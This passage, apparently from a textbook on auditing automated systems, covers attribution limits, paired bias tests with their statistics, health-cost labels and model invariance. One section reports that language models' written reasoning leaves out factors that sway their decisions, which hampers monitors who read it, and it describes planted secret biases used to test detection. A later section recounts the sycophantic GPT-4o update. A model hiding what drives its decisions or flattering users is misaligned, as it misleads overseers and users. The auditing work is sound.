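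Suppose an auditor wants to use an attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near some case, such as "it responds to this input" and "it doesn't". Her sensitivity is the probability that she detects a response when there is one, and her specificity is the probability that she finds none when there is none, each for the least favourable model. If the range of possible models is rich enough, then for any decision rule that uses only the attribution,

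$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin scores exactly 1. The proof uses two models that behave differently near the case but have the same attribution. This is possible because the attribution also depends on how a model behaves far from the case, and that behaviour can be adjusted until the attributions match. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their behaviour near the case determines their behaviour everywhere else.

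This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could identify the inputs to which a network was most sensitive and show whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The networks were small by current standards, and attributions might work better for some other kinds of system, but an auditor would need evidence that hers is one of them.

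The mistake has appeared in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a cancer-trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may be true, but the values alone don't support it.

Later work by Günther and colleagues examines what would make attributions more reliable. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the models that could have produced it to a less complex set. By this standard, an auditor learns nothing useful from SHAP about an arbitrary decision tree, but SHAP becomes informative if she knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients become informative if she knows that the model has only gentle slopes and curves. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such properties, or provide explanations that hold for a region around a case instead of a single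 point.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) question the conditions themselves. They prove that for a smooth model, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and two further conditions gives approximately the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from a reference value, with an error that depends on how curved the model is. They propose dropping completeness and building attributions up from very simple functions. This gives the auditor a choice of methods but no guidance on which one suits her question.

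High attributions also need careful interpretation. In a well-known example of attribution exposing a shortcut, researchers found that an image classifier's attributions highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the common assumption behind such examples, that strongly attributed features must be informative for the task, and argues that a feature's salience drives its attribution instead. If so, a faint but informative part of an image could easily rank near the bottom.

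If an auditor can run the system, it is more dependable to change the input and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a group of ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with a probability above 90%, whether a 5% change in the inputs can shift the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output can't change faster than the inputs do. The method never produces false positives. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, so the auditor still needs a short list of inputs to test.

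## Changing one input at a time to see what the system responds to

In a paired test, an auditor gives a system two inputs that differ in one chosen respect and compares the outputs. Researchers tested people this way long before they tested software. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to studies of discrimination in which researchers sent employers fictitious job applications. In a 2004 study, résumés with distinctively White-sounding names received substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with distinctively Black-sounding names.

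To interpret a result, the auditor has to decide whether the difference between the inputs ought to matter. Let $D(x)$ be the system's decision on input $x$, and let $o(x)$ be the decision that a well-informed person would make. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish two ways to fail:

- $D(x) \ne D(x')$ although $o(x) = o(x')$. The system responds to something irrelevant. The delivery program would fail in this way if it planned a different route for a red van than for a white one.
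- $D(x) = D(x')$ although $o(x) \ne o(x')$. The system ignores something relevant, as when the program sends a van over the same hill on a dry morning and an icy one.

Information can be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. For example, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that the personal details users reveal to language models can improve some answers and lead to stereotyping in others.

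The delivery program is a fixed formula, so one pair can show that it responds to a change in that case. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor needs many pairs and a way to separate the effect of the change from chance.

### Searching for influences that a model does not mention

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people monitoring a model may read that reasoning for signs of trouble. They will miss what *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) calls an unverbalised bias, a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but isn't cited as a reason in its written reasoning. "Bias" is only descriptive here, so the shift need not be unfair.

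Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such factors. They tested seven models from 2025 on three tasks: whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 applications) or admit a student to university (1,500 applications). For each task, the search works as follows:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar ones and picks three from each.
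2. A language model reads these 30 applications and lists attributes that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's religion or the tone of the writing.
3. Another model writes two versions of an application for each attribute, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. A further model checks the versions and rejects the attribute if they also differ in other ways.
4. The tested model decides on the original applications. If it cites an attribute as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the search drops that attribute.
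5. The tested model decides on both versions of each pair. The search counts the pairs in which the decision flips, and drops the attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of them.
6. A statistical test checks whether the flips go mainly in one direction.

The model that proposes attributes in step 2 has no access to the tested model's answers. If it did, it might pick attributes that were related to the decisions by chance, and a test on the same answers would then seem to confirm them. But this also means it can't follow up a suspicious pattern in the answers.

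The fifth step uses only flipped pairs because the others give no evidence that the attribute had any influence. Dismissing a fact from the application as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but just repeating the fact doesn't.

### Counting the flips

The statistical test is McNemar's, which ignores every pair where both versions received the same decision. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the attribute, and $c$ the number in which it approves only the other version. If the attribute has no effect, random flips are equally likely to go either way. The difference $b - c$ then averages zero and has a variance of about $b + c$, which leads to the statistic

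$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

With 60 flips one way and 30 the other, $\chi^2 = 30^2/90 = 10$. A split at least this lopsided would occur by chance with probability $p \approx 0.0016$, which is strong evidence if the auditor tested only one attribute.

An auditor who tests 40 attributes that have no effect, with the usual threshold of 0.05, should expect about two false findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/40 = 0.00125$ and keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. The attribute with 60 and 30 flips doesn't meet this stricter threshold, but a split of 61 to 29 would have, with a $p$ of about 0.0007. The auditor should therefore test the attribute on more applications before concluding that it has no effect.

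Yashwant and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest $p$-value is no more than $0.05k/40$, and counts the $k$ attributes with the smallest $p$-values as findings. A $p$-value of 0.0016 passes if at least one other attribute has a smaller one, because the limit for the second smallest is 0.0025. This procedure suits a first screening that somebody will follow up, but Bonferroni is safer if each finding will become a public accusation.

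To save money, Arcuschin and colleagues start with 200 pairs and roughly double the number at each stage. Checking the results repeatedly creates another risk of false findings. With five equally spaced looks at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. They therefore borrow a rule from clinical trials, named after O'Brien and Fleming. When a fraction $t$ of the data is in, the threshold is

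$$\alpha_t = 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $z$ is chosen to give the desired threshold at $t = 1$. For a final threshold of 0.00125, $z$ is about 3.23. Halfway through, $p$ must be below about 0.000005, so only overwhelming evidence ends a test early. The search also abandons an attribute if simulations give it less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. These rules save about a third of the computing.

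Tests with such strict thresholds miss small effects. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that with 1,600 pairs, a fifth of which get different decisions for their two versions, and a significance threshold of 0.001, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 percentage points. It would miss many real differences of 2 or 3 points.

McNemar's test can also miss an attribute that helps some applicants and harms others. If mentioning a religion changed 60 rejections to approvals and 60 approvals to rejections, $\chi^2$ would be zero. An auditor can check for this by comparing the total number of flips with the number after a placebo edit, such as replacing a word with a synonym. If the placebo flips 20 decisions and mentioning a religion flips 120, the system responds to religion, even though the average effect is zero.

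### What the search found

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a single sentence about religious affiliation. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approved one, and it didn't give religion as a reason for either decision. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often ($p \approx 9 \times 10^{-7}$).

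| Task and model | Version the model favoured | Effect (points) | Share of flipped pairs citing the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
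| Admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |

The search reported 52 biases across the three tasks, with an average effect of 3.4 points, but many of them overlap. When GPT-4.1 screened résumés, the search started with 90 attributes. The model cited 14 of them in its ordinary reasoning and another 45 when its decision flipped. A further 25 did not reach significance, which left 6. Three of those were different ways of changing the applicant's gender, and the other three were different ways of changing race.

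Because the search excludes anything the model cites, it can leave out the largest effects. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested English proficiency separately in the hiring task, it shifted one model's decisions by 21.5 points. The model cited English proficiency in 79% of its responses, so it did not count as unverbalised. An auditor who wants to know what drives decisions should also list the factors the model cites.

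To check whether the search works, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. They instructed it to favour or disfavour applicants according to each of 20 attributes, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the model that checks the reasoning misclassified related language as a stated reason. However, the secret instructions were to always approve or reject applicants based on the attribute, which should be much easier to detect than a shift of 3 points.

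Repeated runs give a better idea of how well the search finds natural biases. In five runs on loan decisions by Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time, biases for formal tone and good English four times, and a bias for minority ethnicity twice. No two runs found opposite biases.

Arcuschin and colleagues advise reading the effects as lower bounds because the search is conservative. That makes sense for the number of biases, but less so for their size. A strict threshold favours attributes whose measured effect happens to be high, so the reported effects may be somewhat too large. When the researchers had new pairs written three times to test Spanish fluency, its measured effect on Gemma 3 12B's hiring decisions was 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points.

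Only 35 of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. The likely explanation is that the method used for the intervals treats the two versions as unrelated samples. Suppose the 90 flips in the earlier example came from 1,000 applications, about half of which the model approves. The effect is 3 points. With $n$ pairs, its standard error is

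$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which gives an interval of 3 ± 1.9 points. Treating the versions as two separate groups of 1,000 applicants gives 3 ± 4.4, which includes zero. An auditor who has gone to the trouble of making pairs should use an interval that takes account of them.

### Finding relevant information that the system ignores

A paired test can also show that a system ignores something important. Suppose the auditor takes 500 routes that cross a hill and has the delivery program replan each one with ice on the hill. The program chooses another road for 13 of them. If experienced drivers would avoid the hill almost every time, the program is neglecting the ice.

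The auditor had to think of ice before she could run this test. She can find ignored information she hasn't thought of by keeping the system's output the same and seeing how much else can change. Jacobsen and colleagues call a system excessively invariant if its output stays the same despite changes that should matter.

In the researchers' simplest example, a network learned to tell whether a point in 100-dimensional space lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. It was right 100% of the time. Yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, along a path the network had not seen in training, without changing its prediction.

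They then studied image classifiers with a network that can run backwards. For each image, the network produces a list of numbers. A few of these, $z_s$, determine the classification and the rest, $z_n$, have no effect on it. The researchers combined $z_s$ from one image with $z_n$ from another and ran the network in reverse,

$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n),$$

where $F$ is the network and $\tilde z_n$ comes from the second image. The resulting picture looks like the second image, but the network gives it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 possible labels as the first. The network's error rate was similar to that of some standard classifiers. A different method produced the same kind of failure in an ordinary network that can't run backwards.

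Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the usual training objective. As with gradient starvation, once a network can predict the label, the objective does little to make it use other relevant features. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$ and adjusting the main network until the classifier can no longer do so. They prove that this helps under particular assumptions about how later data differ from the training data.

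Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, asked people to judge what such changes do. Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. To make a metamer for a network, the researchers recorded its internal activity at one stage of processing a photograph, then adjusted random noise in small steps until the noise produced nearly the same activity. The network classified the result the same way as the photograph.

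People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised many of those matched at a network's early stages, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for those matched at the latest stages, in all ten image networks tested. Two speech-recognition networks showed a similar decline. Other networks often could not recognise a given network's metamers either, which suggests that each network ignores some things the others do not. Auditing one model may therefore reveal little about what another ignores.

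An auditor can apply this idea to the delivery program. Its surface coefficient is 0.05 minutes per point, so raising the surface reading from 1 (dry) to 8 (icy) adds 21 seconds to a forecast. If each kilometre takes 3 minutes, an icy route that is about 120 metres shorter than a dry one gets the same forecast. If the auditor shows drivers both routes and asks whether they are the same job, the drivers will tell her what the forecast leaves out.

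Many of the image metamers look like noise, which no camera is likely to produce. They show that a network has discarded information, but not that this will cause mistakes in ordinary use. In practice, auditors may do better to search real records for pairs of cases that received nearly the same score and ask experts which pairs differ in ways that matter.

Making a system less sensitive to irrelevant changes can also make it ignore relevant ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small irrelevant changes were more likely to ignore relevant changes than classifiers without that training. If a lender trains a model to ignore spelling mistakes, an auditor should check whether its output still changes when a zero is missing from the applicant's income.

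*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures both kinds of failure in models that score how well a caption fits an image. It records how much the score changes when the caption is reworded, and how often the correct caption scores higher than one with the wrong object, colour or number. Both measures are needed because a model that gave every caption the same score would be perfectly stable under rewording but unable to tell correct captions from wrong ones.

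### When language models overlook decisive information

Language models can miss a small change that alters the whole task. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) gave models 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding. Changing one quantifier (a word such as "all" or "some") changed what the program had to do, but only 54% of the models' answers reflected the change. The models also solved 85% of the problems with 90% of the text removed. This suggests they recognised well-known problems and reused a standard solution, so they might respond more to small changes in unfamiliar tasks.

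In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied language models acting as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands and reading the results. They compared how agents performed with and without a complete solution to each task placed where the agent could find it. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing emails and calendars, the agent could read documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". One model, gpt-oss-120b, saw this documentation in 97.54% of its attempts but called the command in only 0.53%. Its success rate was 40.5% without the solution and 43.1% with it.

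Agents made more use of the solutions in Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks done with text commands. They came across the solution in 79–81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37–50%. gpt-oss-120b used the solutions it found 18% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 46% at the highest. On software tasks, giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had found, although they completed more tasks overall.

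An agent might also ignore a planted solution because it has learned not to copy answers, which would be a reason to trust it more. But in tests by Engländer and colleagues, the instructions that most encouraged agents to examine such files also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench tasks, which had no planted solutions. This fits their view that agents overlook useful information more generally. They tested only three model families, and others may behave differently.

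### Changing one thing without changing another

A paired test supports a conclusion about an attribute only if nothing else that matters changes with it. In the religion example, the applicant was called Miguel Garcia and one version described him as Hindu. That combination is possible but unusual, and a model might react to its unusualness instead of the religion. The quality check in *Biases in the Blind Spot* rejected 42% of the candidate attributes for problems with their pairs, and Arcuschin and colleagues say some flawed pairs may still have passed.

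Models that check pairs can disagree widely. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two language models to judge whether an edit had changed only what it was supposed to change. Depending on the test, one accepted 88–97% of the harmless placebo edits, while the other accepted 44–72%. The paper kept only edits that both models accepted, but cautions that agreement doesn't prove an edit is clean.

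When a language model rewrites a résumé to suggest a different gender or age, it may also make the applicant sound more or less qualified. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, therefore generate neutral résumés first and add demographic details in a separate step. They also recommend using one family of models to write the résumés and another to rank them, in case a model prefers its own style. In their example audit, one borderline warning came from the neutral résumés. An auditor without neutral résumés for comparison might have blamed such a result on a demographic change.

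Some attributes can't be changed without changing others. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, one of the judges found that swapping the group named in a comment also changed the comment's toxicity about half the time. The swap can turn a neutral remark into an insult, so a model that responds differently may be responding to the insult rather than to the group.

The bias for Spanish fluency raises a similar problem, since a résumé that mentions Spanish may suggest both a useful skill and a Hispanic background. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to separate these by comparing Spanish with French, German and Mandarin on four models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points. French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2 points, and Mandarin had a large effect on only one model. This is weak evidence that ethnicity plays some part, because each comparison used only 200 pairs and none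 of the effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Indirect markers in hiring

Employers sometimes remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination. An auditor who then tests the system by changing names will find no effect, because the system never receives them. Other details may still reveal who the applicant is.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 language models assessed résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore. The researchers left out names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women, producing 4,000 variants. The models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from these details. For Gemini 3 Flash, the $F_1$ score for ethnicity fell from 0.97 with all the details to 0.13 with none, and languages accounted for nearly all of the difference.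 Gender was harder to infer from any single type of detail, but all the types together raised the score from 0.47 to 0.98.

The markers also affected the models' choices. When models compared each variant with a version without markers, résumés with Chinese male markers did best on average, and those with Indian markers did worst. When models scored each résumé separately, Malay women ranked last. These rankings were fairly consistent across models. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged about 6.5 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons.

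A robotics club on a résumé may indicate technical skill as well as gender. Tan and colleagues reply that the groups' ranking was similar across occupations dominated by men, by women and by neither. They also tested résumés that differed only in the language listed, for jobs with no language requirement. The version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models. Job skills are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although a Singaporean employer might value Mandarin even when the advertisement doesn't mention it.

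The neutral résumés have no section on languages and hobbies, so a model might prefer a variant just because it contains more information. The gaps between demographic groups are therefore better evidence of bias than the gap between each group and the neutral version.

Asking the models for a brief rationale did not reliably reduce the gap between groups. The average gap rose from 0.065 to 0.072 in head-to-head comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in separate scoring. Some models improved and others got worse, and none of the overall changes was statistically significant.

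These results differ in direction from those of Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that every gender bias in their main results favoured women and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. The two studies used different models, countries and markers, and only Arcuschin and colleagues excluded biases that the models openly cited. An employer can't assume that either pattern applies to its own system, so it should test the system on the résumés it receives.

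Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, uses paired tests to find individual applicants whom a system may have treated unfairly. The auditor divides the inputs into qualifications and protected attributes with their close proxies. She then calculates

$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P \to 0}),$$

where $s$ is the system's score and $x_{P \to 0}$ is the same applicant with the protected inputs set to the values of the advantaged group. If the change moves the score across the threshold for rejection, she flags the decision for review.

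A large $\Delta$ may not change the decision if the applicant is far from the threshold, while a small one can decide a close case. An auditor who can obtain scores should therefore record them as well as the final decisions. Small changes to many scores may affect decisions later if the employer raises the threshold.

Barach tested the method on census data about income and on the COMPAS data. Correcting the flagged decisions brought the groups' selection rates much closer together, but not close enough to meet the American four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The inputs he had classed as qualifications also carried information about the protected groups. He acknowledges that the audit can't detect the influence of proxies the auditor hasn't listed.

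Treating more inputs as protected would not settle which ones to hold fixed, because an input such as education may be correlated with race and still be relevant to a job. If the auditor changes race and holds education fixed, she measures how the system treats equally educated applicants of different races. If she changes both, the result also includes differences in education that arose before anyone applied. Both measurements are reasonable, and an audit report should state which one the auditor made.

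### Factors that the pairs leave out

The auditor doesn't have to give the automated search a list of attributes to test, but the search still depends on which attributes its instructions emphasise. Arcuschin and colleagues told the model that proposes attributes to pay special attention to protected characteristics, which may help explain why most of the biases they found concern gender, race or religion. An auditor can add candidates from her own list.

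A result may also depend on the text around the pair. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) tested how models infer a person's gender from text, and found that adding even a little uninformative context could change the results. Correlations with stereotypes disappeared, and irrelevant features dominated the predictions. Auditors should therefore run pairs inside the deployed system's full prompt, with typical documents and conversation history.

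The delivery program has no input for stairs, so a paired test can't vary them. If a language model planned the routes, the auditor could add a sentence about a fifth-floor flat to the model's instructions and see whether the plan changed. A change would show that the model can use the information, but she would have to find out separately that the firm wasn't supplying it.

Changing one input at a time is more complicated with agents because they can look for information themselves. *ACCORD* (2026) separates failures in which an agent overlooked information it already had from those in which it never obtained the information. Some agents found the right document but didn't read it because they assumed they knew its format. Others finished part of a task with tools they had already seen and didn't check whether the rest required another tool. An auditor who pastes the missing document into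 the prompt will learn whether the agent can use it, but not whether the agent would have opened it.

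## Measuring outcomes that the objective leaves out

Varying the delivery program's inputs shows what changes its routes. It doesn't show what the routes do to the people who drive them, so the auditor has to measure that separately. She can do this in four steps:

1. Name the outcome people want, without reference to the system's score.
2. Find a measure of that outcome that doesn't depend on the objective.
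3. Compare the measure across cases that the system scores alike.
4. Track the measure as the score improves.

For fatigue, the outcome might be that drivers finish a shift alert enough to drive home safely, and the end-of-shift reaction test could measure this. Planned hours at the wheel would be a poor measure because they come from the program's own forecast and would leave out stairs if the forecast did.

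For the third step, let $R$ be the system's score, $H$ the measured outcome and $G$ a group of cases, such as routes through districts with many tall buildings. The auditor checks whether

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R = r, G = a] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid R = r, G = b]$$

at every score $r$. She holds the score fixed because the system treats cases with the same score alike.

The fourth step might give her these figures:

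| Month | Minutes per parcel | Average reaction time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| March | 4.0 | 290 |
| April | 3.8 | 288 |
| May | 3.6 | 305 |
| June | 3.5 | 330 |

With 100 tests a month and a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of about 5.7 milliseconds. April's small improvement could easily be chance, but May's rise of 17 milliseconds is three standard errors. Neth's rule is to stop optimising when things start getting worse, and May's rise is the warning the firm needs to follow it. Hot weather might also slow drivers down, so the auditor should run the same test at a depot where people still plan the routes.

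### Illness at the same risk score

The best-known audit of this kind examined the health-care algorithm that Laufer and colleagues discuss. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in 2019, studied it at a large academic hospital. (The figure of 200 million Americans a year is an industry estimate for all tools of this type, not for this one alone.)

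Health systems use these tools to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. At this hospital, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. A score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider whether the patient should join.

The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, as well as records of what later happened to the patients. Outside auditors rarely get all of these. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict the total cost of each patient's care in the next year. It did not use race as an input.

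Obermeyer and colleagues measured the need for care by counting the active chronic conditions in each patient's medical records. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

Counting conditions gives mild and severe ones the same weight, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier studies of diabetes, the gap in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

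The count also omits any condition that a doctor has not diagnosed. Black patients in the sample made 4.3 outpatient visits a year and White patients made 4.9. If fewer visits left more of Black patients' illnesses undiagnosed, the true gap was probably larger than the measured one.

The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients later cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost \$35,541 and \$34,059 respectively. An auditor who compared predicted and actual costs by race would have found almost nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable and well-measured quantity.

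Black patients cost \$1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other possible reasons for the lower cost, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and doctors' biases. They also cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Whatever the causes, predicting cost more accurately would not have closed the gap in illness.

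To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Changing what the algorithm predicts

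Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms in the same way, except that each predicted a different outcome, or label. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
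| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group then accounts for somewhat less of the total cost and more of the illness. The share of Black patients is still well below the simulation's 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, while a predictor has only the previous year's claims.

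The hospital's doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made it 18.3%, and chance could easily explain that difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. A firm that relies on staff to overrule its system should check how often they do so and for whom.

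After their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop better measures of health for a future version. The 84% reduction comes from that experiment and isn't evidence of what any hospital later used.

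The audit also does not establish whether the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. Health systems assume that they do, but some patients may be too ill for extra appointments to help much. To test this assumption, an auditor would need to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without the programme.

### What followed the health study

New York's regulators responded within days. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that they asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum makes the algorithm, to show that there was no problem or stop using it. The company defended the product. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identifies the algorithm as Impact Pro and quotes the regulators' view that the results were unlawful whether or not anyone intended them.

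Federal rules changed in 2024 to prohibit discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care, and to require health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that changing priorities and a reorganisation of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had made enforcement less certain. In June 2026, HHS announced that a court had struck down gender identity provisions in the wider rule. According to HHS (2026), the rule's core protections remain in effect.

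Researchers have also looked for ways to catch such a label earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests the AEquity method on the same case and reports that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, are enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the developer and the hospital should have checked before release what the cost label measured and for whom. It adds that only data collected after release can show who enrols, because enrolment also depends on trust, language and whether staff reach people.

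Sometimes cost is the only label a developer has. The usual advice is then to give the algorithm every available input, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra inputs can make it worse at finding the people who need help. Let $Y$ be the true outcome and $Y'$ the proxy. Let $A = \mathbb{E}[Y' \mid X, Z]$ be the best prediction of the proxy from all the inputs, and $B = \mathbb{E}[Y' \mid X]$ the best prediction without the inputs $Z$. Their theorem can take the form

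$$\mathbb{E}[(A - Y)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(B - Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(A \mid X)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(A, Y \mid X)].$$

The variance can't be negative, so leaving out $Z$ gives predictions at least as close to the truth if, among cases with the same $X$, the fuller prediction $A$ is unrelated to the true outcome or moves in the opposite direction.

Suppose the parcel firm uses repair bills as a proxy for wear on its vans. Vans that park next to the garage get repairs for every small fault, while vans at distant depots go in only when something breaks. If two vans had the same bill last year, the one next to the garage probably had less wear. Its location predicts a higher bill next year but less wear, so a program that uses location to predict bills will be worse at predicting wear than one that ignores it.

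Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on synthetic patient data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. They compared two models that predicted cost, one using all 150 inputs and the other using the 128 that remained without past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

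A residual test shows only that a neglected input would improve predictions of the proxy, which limits what an auditor can recommend. To find out whether the input would also improve predictions of the true outcome, she needs some data on that outcome, even from a small sample.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, without a measure of sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode.

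OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as the company wanted. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly gave good results. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users.

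Some expert testers who talked with the model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related issues, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. Managers had to weigh good figures against a few testers' unease, and they released the update.

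The A/B test wasn't independent of the objective, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and the test also counted those ratings. If training taught the model to please users at the expense of accuracy, a test of whether users were pleased would favour the new version.

An auditor could have written questions in which a user states a false belief or proposes a reckless plan, and had people judge whether each reply gave sound advice. She could then have compared these judgments across replies with similar user ratings, and repeated the test for each new version. If ratings had risen while fewer replies gave sound advice, the result would have been hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

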